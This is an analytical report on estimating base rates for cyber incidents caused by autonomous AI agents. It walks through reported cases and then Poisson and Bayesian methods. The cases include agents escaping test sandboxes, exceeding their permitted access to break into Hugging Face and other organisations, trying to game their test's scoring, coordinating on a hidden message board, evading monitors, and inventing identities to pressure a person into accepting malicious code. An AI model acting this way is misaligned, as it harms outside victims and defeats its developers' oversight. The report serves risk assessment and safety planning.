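# Forecasting cyber incidents involving autonomous AI agents: base rates, historical analogues and how to check the forecast

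## What is being forecast, and which incidents are on record

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps using software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. Companies use these agents to write code, search the web and test computer security. Since late 2025, several AI companies and one government institute have also reported agents attacking computer systems without the owners' permission, and often getting in. Anyone forecasting the next year or two, such as an insurer setting its terms or a security agency planning its staffing, has about a year of cases to work from. Most became public between July and September 2026.

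The event being forecast is an *agent cyber incident*, in which an autonomous AI agent gains access to, disrupts or damages computer systems without their owner's permission, whether or not a person intended it. For example, an agent that logs in to a stranger's database during a test, using a password it found online, has caused an incident even if nobody asked it to.

The obvious way to forecast such events is to count past ones. A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of time or per opportunity. For example, a town with six house fires in three years has a base rate of two a year. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate that rate. The town's rate will be different if the forecaster counts only fires in wooden houses. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for the event, such as test runs, agents in use or years observed. A lab that runs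 ten thousand tests has a hundred times the exposure of one that runs a hundred.

Forecasters rely on comparison when there are too few past incidents to calculate a rate. A *historical analogue* is a past case that the forecaster picks because it resembles the present situation in ways that should affect the outcome. One candidate is the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than its author intended. A *qualitative forecast* states in words what kind of event will happen, in what order events will happen, or how likely they are, without a calculated rate. An example is "The next serious incident will probably begin inside a company's own tests."

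### Three kinds of incident under one name

Headlines about "rogue AI" cover three very different kinds of incident. In misuse, a person directs an agent to attack. In a testing incident, an agent exceeds the limits of a trial run by its developer or an outside evaluator. In an ordinary-use incident, an agent exceeds its limits while doing everyday work.

The number of misuse incidents depends on what attackers want and which models they can get. Testing incidents depend on how many risky tests the labs run and how well they isolate them. Ordinary-use incidents depend on how many people give agents real passwords and permissions. A lab that cuts its test machines off from the internet will have fewer testing incidents, but this won't reduce the number of attackers.

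Most of the testing cases come from cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluator tells a model to break into a practice system, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of data (a "capture-the-flag" exercise), and switches off some of the safety filters that customers would get, to find out the most the model can do. The agents in these cases had been told to attack but chose the wrong target, so the cases are a poor guide to what an agent does when asked to do an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

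### From the espionage campaign to Hugging Face

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that misused Claude. It disclosed the operation on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided what data to take.

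Most people would say that counts as an agent acting largely on its own, though it is a judgement call. An operation that Anthropic had identified in June 2025 does not count, because humans directed it throughout. As for harm, the victims lost data to a foreign intelligence operation, but Anthropic did not name them or quantify the loss, and it could see only what happened on its own service.

This is probably not the only misuse case. The malware library Malpedia lists a later Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, with 37 group codes attached. Adding 37 to the count would be a mistake, because some of those groups may have used Claude only as an adviser, not as an agent.

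Far fewer incidents are on record from ordinary use. The best-known candidate, from early 2026, involved an AI agent inside Meta and barely fits the definition, because the agent did not expose any data itself. It posted a wrong answer to an employee's technical question on an internal forum without waiting for approval. Another employee acted on the answer, and for about two hours this exposed sensitive company and user data to people without permission to see it, according to Briefly.

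There may be many more incidents than those on record. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a survey by the identity-security company SailPoint in which 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems. If even a small part of those events would meet the definition, ordinary use produces far more incidents than anyone has published. But SailPoint sells products that address this problem, and some of the events reported may have been trivial.

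The largest case so far became public on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in by an AI agent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the break-in. It had been testing them in a cybersecurity evaluation, in an environment without direct internet access. Between the two announcements, an outsider would most likely have classified the case as misuse.

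Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mostly looking for a way to fool the program that would score their test. The attack counts as one incident because the 700 agents shared a message board, a goal and a set of stolen credentials.

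According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers.

How the case came to light matters as much as its size. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI had seen parts of the activity for weeks. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an evaluation run whose agents were behaving the same way, but on-call staff decided that the run did not need to be stopped. The full investigation began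 after an alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's own network. Nobody connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion until a day later, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

OpenAI disclosed smaller cases around the same time. A day before the Hugging Face announcement, it described a pre-release model that had left its sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which a test runs) and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 5 August it disclosed two more models that had escaped their tests, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

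### What the other labs found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its old test transcripts on 23 July. By the next day it had found the incidents it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet had led to break-ins at real organisations. Four of the six hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April. In each incident, the prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured environment from Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open.

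The harm varied. One model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems was at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

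BTW Media warned against dividing three by 141,006 to estimate how often incidents occur, because the runs differed in model, date and opportunity, and because Anthropic was searching for incidents, not running an experiment designed to measure their frequency.

While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. That made four incidents in seven runs, all in evaluations that the same partner had built. Anthropic reported this on 9 September, after scanning roughly 481 million transcripts and finding no other case of similar or worse severity. It also revised its account of the earlier incidents, adding deleted records to the harm. In July, Anthropic had leaned towards an operational failure as the explanation, but it now blamed the models' recklessness and their habit of interpreting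 evidence in whatever way let them continue. The reported severity and cause of an incident can therefore change weeks after a forecaster has recorded it.

A similar incident at Meta became public on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a capture-the-flag test and broken into an outside organisation, according to a letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular had again supplied the test environment, and its spokesperson called the fault the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, as reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Neither the victim's name nor the extent of the damage is public.

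The OECD's AI incident monitor, which carries machine-written summaries of news stories, has two entries for this case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. A forecaster who takes counts from the downloaded data would therefore count one incident twice, with contradictory accounts of the harm.

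On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own *Incident Report* on a cyber challenge it ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It stressed that these "were not separate incidents", since most came from one sustained effort by one agent. In the worst sequence, that agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

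AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the activity was not an escape, though headlines suggested one. An alarm for unusual outgoing traffic caught it on 28 July, and staff ended the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The definition requires access, disruption or damage, so on a strict reading much of this was an attempted incident. A forecaster has to decide whether to include attempts before counting incidents.

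METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Did agents breach hundreds of systems?

In September the number of affected sites began to rise. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The wiki's administrator had been deleting their pages as early as June. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the episode at the time because it classed it as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing its task in ways its makers did not intend, and reserved the term "security incident" for cases like Hugging Face.

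Outside researchers then traced agents linked to OpenAI to at least 10 more websites. The agents spammed these sites but did not hack into them (The Indian Express, *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to one of the sites, a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

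Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among them. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the notices cover bypassed access controls and the use of exposed credentials, but also edits to public wiki pages and strain on online services. This is the closest published figure to the claim that agents have breached hundreds of systems, but it does not support that claim, because only an unknown share of the notified organisations suffered a break-in.

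Together, the reports describe between ten and twenty organisations as broken into, depending on how many make a "handful". The number of machines is larger but still in the dozens, because agents' code ran on 41 server workers at Hugging Face and on the 15 systems that installed the booby-trapped package. A forecast of "incidents" has to define its unit first, since that summer's events at Hugging Face alone could count as 1, 41 or 700.

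### What this record gives a forecaster

The incidents on record have perhaps half a dozen separate causes. Four Anthropic incidents and Meta's involved the same testing firm, Irregular, which described Meta's as a repeat of the fault Anthropic had already disclosed. The wiki takeover and the Hugging Face attack came from the same swarm of OpenAI agents. AISI's case is not wholly separate, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each also appear in another company's incident. Google has also acknowledged a case, which it traced to a misconfigured test.

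Nearly all of the recorded incidents happened during training or testing. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Both may be right, but incidents elsewhere may also go unreported. Labs keep transcripts of their tests and can search them, while a small business that gives an agent its passwords may keep no such records and have no reason to publish them.

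The known damage is limited to stolen credentials, stolen private code and data, some deleted records, and hours of cleanup. The espionage campaign may have done more damage than any of the accidents, and its victims have the most reason to keep quiet.

The table lists the main cases in the order they happened. People learned of them in a different order, which is the most awkward feature of the record.

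| Case | Happened | Became public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Detected mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring of its service |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in testing | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Search of old transcripts |
| Three other Claude models, in testing | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Search of old transcripts |
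| OpenAI agents on wikis and other websites | May to July 2026 | September 2026 | Largely outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face's own detection, then an OpenAI alert |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Network alarm |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, in testing | Not public | 5 August 2026 | Not public |

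A forecaster counting incidents on 15 July 2026 would have had one clear case, the espionage campaign, although the January and April break-ins, the wiki takeover and the Hugging Face attack had already happened. The count rose in late July partly because people had started looking. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," the former US defence official Gregory Allen told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. He added that nobody knows how widespread autonomous hacking is. Published searches that find nothing, like METR's, would help a good deal, because without them outsiders can't tell a lab that has had no incidents from one that has not checked.

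## Calculating a base rate from a handful of incidents

A forecaster can estimate a base rate by dividing the number of incidents by the length of time they cover. Six break-ins in a year give an estimate of six a year, but the true rate might be two or thirteen. There might also be no steady rate to estimate.

The standard tool for small counts is the *Poisson model*, which assumes that events happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ events a year and the record covers t years, the expected number of events is λt. The probability of seeing exactly k events is

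P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). The probability of seeing no events is e^(−λt), so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of one event every eight years, the probability of at least one in the coming year is 11.8%. The yearly rate and the yearly probability are nearly equal when events are rare, but the difference grows as events become more common. At two events a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 86%.

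Statisticians also use the formula in reverse, to find which expected numbers of events are consistent with a given record. For a record of two events, the *exact 95% interval* runs from 0.24 to 7.22. If the expected number were 7.22, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer events, and if it were 0.24, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more. When the Poisson assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true expected number at least 95% of the time.

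| Events seen | Exact 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 30 |
| 6 | 2.20 to 13.06 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 4 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

To get a yearly rate, the forecaster divides both limits by the number of years.

### Two worms in sixteen years

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, calculates a base rate from two incidents, WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. They are the only "data-damaging" worms (self-spreading programs that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data) that the report counts as having caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009. Halstead and Righetti assume a constant probability from 2009 to 2025 and divide two by 16, which gives around a 13% chance of such an attack each year.

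The exact interval for two events in 16 years runs from 0.015 to 0.45 events a year, or a yearly probability of 1.5% to 36%. That is anywhere from one billion-dollar worm every 66 years to one about every two years. Someone deciding whether to insure against worms would want a narrower range than two events can give.

Even that interval overstates the evidence, because the two attacks were not independent. According to Halstead and Righetti, both used exploits (tools for taking advantage of software flaws) that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both attacks followed within two months. Two unrelated events falling at random in a 16-year period would have about a 2% chance of occurring within two months of each other. Counting the leak as the event gives one event in 16 years and an interval of 0.0016 to 0.35 a year.

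The base rate also depends on the start date. Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly launched worms from 1998 to 2005, and that better security then made this much harder. Starting in 2009 excludes that period, which is defensible if those conditions won't return. Starting in 2017 would give two events in nine years, or 22% a year, while starting in 2018 would give none in eight years. The forecaster should choose the start date before counting, based on a change in the world at that point.

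Damage estimates rest on even less data. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry at roughly $1 billion and from NotPetya at roughly $10 billion, and from these they derive an expected loss on the order of $1 billion a year. The simple average is $0.7 billion a year, but it would be $0.06 billion without NotPetya.

### How much the starting belief matters

Bayesian forecasters combine the count with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses their belief about the rate before seeing the data. A gamma distribution is convenient for Poisson counts because it works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* events in *b* years. After *k* real events in *t* real years, the new estimate of the rate is (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*).

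The table applies four priors to the two worms. The sceptic starts by expecting one such worm every 50 years. The fourth forecaster thinks the years around 2000, when worms were common, are still relevant and gives them the weight of four events in eight years. These two priors are invented for illustration.

| Prior | Estimated yearly rate | 95% range | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|---|
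| Jeffreys, a standard "low-information" choice (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 0.16 | 0.026 to 0.40 | 14% |
| Flat, with every rate equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.19 | 0.039 to 0.45 | 17% |
| Sceptic (a = 1, b = 50) | 0.045 | 0.009 to 0.11 | 4% |
| Early worm years count (a = 4, b = 8) | 0.25 | 0.092 to 0.49 | 22% |

Depending on the prior, the same two worms give estimates from 4% to 22%. Even the flat prior, which sounds neutral, raises the estimate by half, because it adds one imaginary event without adding any time. With ten times the evidence (20 events in 160 years), the choice of prior would hardly matter, because the four estimated rates would all lie between 0.10 and 0.14.

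Priors are still worth using. With only two events, the estimate has to depend mostly on some outside belief, and a forecaster who writes that belief down lets other people challenge it. A sensible habit is to publish the result under two or three priors. If the decision changes with the prior, the disagreement is about the prior, and more arithmetic on the count won't settle it.

### When nothing has happened yet

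A record with no incidents can still be used to estimate an upper limit on the incident rate. If each test run independently has probability p of an incident, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*, a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n.

In AISI's cyber challenge, for example, Mythos 5 had 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, and the five other models had 44 between them. All ten runs with unauthorised actions involved Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs, so the upper limit on their rate is 3/44, or about 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was one in 35, or about 3%, which is below that limit. The 44 runs are therefore no evidence that the other five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

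The rule of three needs a number of trials, so the value of METR's clean scan of its own evaluations depends on how many runs it covered. Three hundred clean runs would put the upper limit on the incident rate at 1%, and 30,000 would put it at 0.01%.

It also needs trials that resemble the activity being forecast. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI's internal monitor had analysed tens of millions of runs by coding agents over five months and had raised no alerts at the highest severity. Even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million, the rule of three would give an upper limit of three in ten million runs. Four months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack came out of a cybersecurity evaluation, while the clean record came from everyday coding, so anyone who had used the March figure as a general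 rate for OpenAI's agents would have been badly wrong.

A record with no incidents also covers only the activity that the monitor could check. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that 75 to 94% of internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring.

### Four in 100,000, or eight in 100?

Two published counts look like incident rates. Anthropic reported break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 per 100,000. AISI reported unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per 100, which is about 1,900 times Anthropic's figure.

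Small numbers don't explain the gap. The exact interval for Anthropic's figure runs from 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, and AISI's runs from about 4 to 15 per 100. Even the nearest ends are more than 400 times apart. The two organisations measured different things:

- **What counted.** Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. AISI also counted attempts that failed.
- **The task.** Anthropic searched many kinds of cybersecurity exercise. AISI studied a single challenge, and in some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going out of bounds.
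- **Internet access.** AISI switched it on deliberately. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude *could* have reached the internet, whether or not it did.
- **The model.** Mythos 5 accounts for nine of AISI's ten runs, which is 21% of the runs it took part in. The 8% figure is an average over models that behaved very differently, and another mix would have produced another average.

The choice of denominator can make an even larger difference within one company. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The updated total of seven runs in 481 million is 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, for almost the same set of break-ins. The rate was much higher in a simulated exercise Anthropic built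 whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, and each class has its own frequency. A 60-year-old marathon runner has one risk of dying this year as a 60-year-old and another as a marathon runner. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects every account of probability that gives enough guidance to set a number, including those that don't define probability as frequency. So a forecaster can't avoid it by calling the figure a personal judgement. Hájek's answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On that view, the probability that an agent breaks in somewhere is always a probability given a certain model, task and set of permissions.

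A narrower reference class resembles the target more closely but contains fewer cases. Hardly anyone needs a forecast for a class as narrow as "Mythos 5, on this challenge, with open internet and the filters off."

Neither test figure applies to ordinary use. If a company's agents did a million office tasks a day, they would break into other organisations about 40 times a day at Anthropic's July rate, and take about 80,000 unauthorised actions a day at AISI's. Nobody has observed rates like these. The test agents, unlike office agents, had been told to attack, and AISI declined to estimate how likely such behaviour is outside testing. The figures are useful for forecasting the next round of similar tests.

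Wider definitions cause the same problem when the forecaster counts incidents instead of runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents. These include agents faking results or acting against their users' intentions, so most may not involve breaking into computers. News-based databases are even looser. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents into one entry. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers only OpenAI's, which therefore seem to appear twice, as Meta's did.

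### Many agents, one event

The Poisson model assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. Incidents involving AI agents easily violate this assumption, because the agents can share tools, instructions and mistakes.

The Hugging Face attack is the extreme case of agents influencing one another. METR reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 700 took part in the attack, a participation rate of a few per cent at most. This rate doesn't measure each agent's own chance of going astray, because the attack grew out of projects that agents organised on the main message board. One agent had set up the board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. Without it, there might have been no attack. AISI's ten runs were not fully independent either, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

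Separate companies can also share a fault. Irregular, the firm that ran the tests in Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the internet from a misconfigured Irregular test. Excluding OpenAI's case, at least eight organisations suffered break-ins during Irregular's tests in 2026. Eight independent events in a year would give an interval of 3.5 to 15.8 events a year. If one fault caused all eight, they count as one event, and the interval is 0.03 to 5.6.

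Whether incidents are independent or come in batches matters most when estimating the chance of a quiet year. Suppose break-ins average eight a year. If they are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 3,000. If they come in batches of eight, with one batch a year on average, the chance is 37%. Batches leave the average unchanged but make both quiet years and very bad years far more common. A forecaster can account for this by estimating separately how often a new cause appears and how many incidents each cause produces before somebody fixes it.

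### Counting opportunities

Opportunities for incidents involving agents have varied from year to year, but a yearly rate assumes they stay about the same. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and added more as its models improved. On 23 July 2026 it paused all of these evaluations. A count per calendar year gives months with many evaluations the same weight as months with none.

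Dividing incidents by runs is better, but runs vary in length. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A thousand 30-hour runs contain 180 times as many working hours as a thousand ten-minute runs, and an agent that has been stuck for a day has had far more chances to stray from its task. Agent-hours are probably a better denominator than runs where a lab can supply them.

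It would be best to count only the dangerous opportunities. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) identifies three conditions common to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. After its incident, AISI began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. If labs cut the number of runs that meet all three conditions by 90%, testing incidents should fall by about 90% even if the models don't improve. A forecast would reflect that drop if it used a rate per dangerous run instead of a rate per year.

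For ordinary use and misuse, the forecaster has no such denominator. Nobody publishes how many agents hold working passwords, or how many criminals have tried to use an agent. The forecaster can use a substitute, such as the number of business users, if they disclose it.

### Counts that grow when people look

The public record includes only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. If incidents happen at rate λ and outsiders learn of a fraction p of them, the record grows at rate λp, and the record alone isn't enough to work out either λ or p. If a burst of searching raised p from 10% to 50%, the rate of published incidents would rise fivefold even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

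Sometimes a second search allows a rough estimate of p. Anthropic's July scan found three of the four incidents that the company now knows about, which gives an estimate of 75%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out any incident that neither search identified.

Outside the labs, p depends on the victim. IST notes that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI for its own defence, which may have made the intrusion easier to detect. Fortune reported that researchers tracing OpenAI's agents across the web found signs of them at Vanderbilt University because a public statistics page there had logged tens of thousands of requests for one address. Without public logs, they would have found nothing there. Researchers also can't always tell whose agents they have found. The research lab Transluce reported failed hacking attempts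 on a Canadian government site but could not confidently link them to OpenAI, according to Associated Press. The forecaster needs a rule for such cases before they arise.

Searching also changes the mix of known incidents. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was prioritising its review by severity while also examining milder abuse such as spam-like activity. If the worst cases come out first, later disclosures will raise the count and lower the average severity, even if agents' behaviour has not changed.

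Incidents can also take months to become public, so counts for recent months may be too low. Google's May break-ins became public on 18 September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. Australia's prime minister revealed on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health-statistics portal on 18 June. Insurers add an allowance to the most recent months for losses "incurred but not reported". A forecaster working in December 2026 should do the same, or at least not take a low autumn count as evidence that incidents have become less frequent.

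### A rate that will not hold still

An average of past years is a sound forecast only if the coming year resembles them. When the rate is rising, the average is too low. If the rate doubles every six months, its average over the past 24 months is about 0.34 times today's level, and its average over the next 12 months will be about 2.16 times today's level. The old average therefore understates the coming year by a factor of 6.4.

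| If the rate doubles every | The past 24-month average understates the next 12 months by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 6.4 |
| 3.6 months | 18 |

The last row uses a real doubling time, but for AI capability rather than incidents. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Incidents may not grow at the same rate.

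But incidents won't necessarily increase as fast as capability, because an incident also requires a route out of the sandbox or a working password, an agent inclined to use it, and a target with weak defences. The models in Anthropic's first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a lack of skill wasn't what had prevented such incidents earlier. Models can also become less inclined to take harmful actions as they become more skilled. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic is cautious about how far simulations carry over to the real world. Some evidence suggests that capability does matter. According to IST, earlier OpenAI models met the same sandbox obstacle as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but gave up. Greater capability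 or persistence may therefore cause a sudden jump from no incidents to several rather than a gradual increase.

The incident record is also still too small to estimate a growth rate from. If five of six independent events fell in the second half of the period, the underlying rate may not have risen. A constant rate would put at least five of the six there 11% of the time, and better searching could also produce the pattern. With so few independent events on record, it is better to run the forecast under several assumptions, such as a flat rate, a rate that doubles in a year and one that halves after the labs fix their test environments, and to show how much the results differ.

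### Before calling it a rate

A forecaster can put these questions to any count of agent incidents, including one in somebody else's report.

1. **Would two people get the same count?** Give both of them the written definition and the same ten cases. If they disagree, fix the definition first.
2. **How many separate causes are there?** Merge incidents that share a fault, a leak or a message board. With fewer than about five causes left, publish the interval and drop the single figure.
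3. **Out of how many opportunities?** Name the unit, such as runs or agent-hours. If nobody knows the total, the result is a count per year of *known* incidents.
4. **Who was looking, and when did they start?** If the search widened partway through, count only the part that people searched with the same care throughout, and make an allowance for recent months.
5. **Do the past cases share the target's task, permissions and model?** A rate from hacking tests can inform a forecast about hacking tests. For office agents it is at most a weak hint.
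6. **Has anything important changed since?** Look for new models, new safeguards and growth in use. If the effect could be larger than the width of the interval, the interval is the wrong measure of uncertainty.
7. **Does a reasonable change of prior or start date reverse the decision?** If so, report the versions side by side.

AISI's figure of ten in 122 passes most of these questions as a description of one challenge in one week of July, but it fails the fifth as a rate for AI agents in general. A forecaster can still publish a count that fails by leaving off "per year" and giving the count's date and the search that produced it, as in "at least eight organisations broken into during one firm's tests, known by December 2026".

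## Judging models that predict incident rates

When there are too few recorded incidents to give a usable rate, a forecaster can try a model that adds other information, such as the growth in news reports about AI, the timing of errors in agents' logs, or experts' estimates of what attackers can do. Few such models exist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent", although incident forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields. None of the models below gives a ready-made rate for agent cyber incidents, but forecasters can use each one to answer a narrower question.

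### Extending the trend in reported incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Contributors find most of them in the news. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). That is enough to fit a trend, and one forecasting model did so with *Poisson regression*, which lets the expected number of events change from year to year. Leaving out some smoothing, the model is

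log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

Because of the logarithm, the expected count changes by a fixed factor each year, e^b before 2021 and e^(b + c) afterwards. The last term, a "hinge", lets growth speed up in 2021, when the developers saw the recorded numbers start to climb. They also gave recent years more weight and scaled up the unfinished latest year using the usual monthly pattern. For example, if 60% of a year's incidents normally arrive by August, 150 incidents by August become 250 for the year. They used a separate regression to divide the total among categories such as misinformation and malicious use, and repeated simulations to produce a 90% range.

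The model projects 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. Over five years, that means growth of 43 to 62% a year, or a doubling every 17 to 23 months.

The model's developers tested it by fitting it to earlier years and predicting 2022, 2023 and 2024. It did not beat a simple extension of the recent average every year, but it was much more accurate in 2024, when recorded incidents surged. Three years provide little evidence, and the developers then used the errors from those years to set the width of their forecast ranges. They also chose where to put the hinge after seeing incidents rise. The full count for 2026 will be a fairer test.

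Even a good result wouldn't show whether the model predicts how many incidents occur or how many are reported. Its developers say that they forecast *recorded* incidents, and that number, like any public count, can rise simply because more incidents come to light.

The bias could also run the other way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says underreporting is probably by far the larger effect. If so, the actual number of incidents may be growing faster than the number in the database.

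A Poisson regression accounts for chance variation but not for changes in reporting. The database has 233 incidents for 2024, and under the model a count of that size has a standard deviation of about 15 (the square root of 233). A change in who collects reports could easily move the total by more than that, since one person compiled about half of the database's reports.

The mix of incidents has changed too. According to MIT's classification of the database, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. A wave of deepfake scams would therefore raise the projected total even if agents stopped breaking into computers.

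*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that the database sometimes puts closely related events under one title. It still describes such databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. A lower bound can support a claim that at least a certain number of incidents happened, but not a growth rate.

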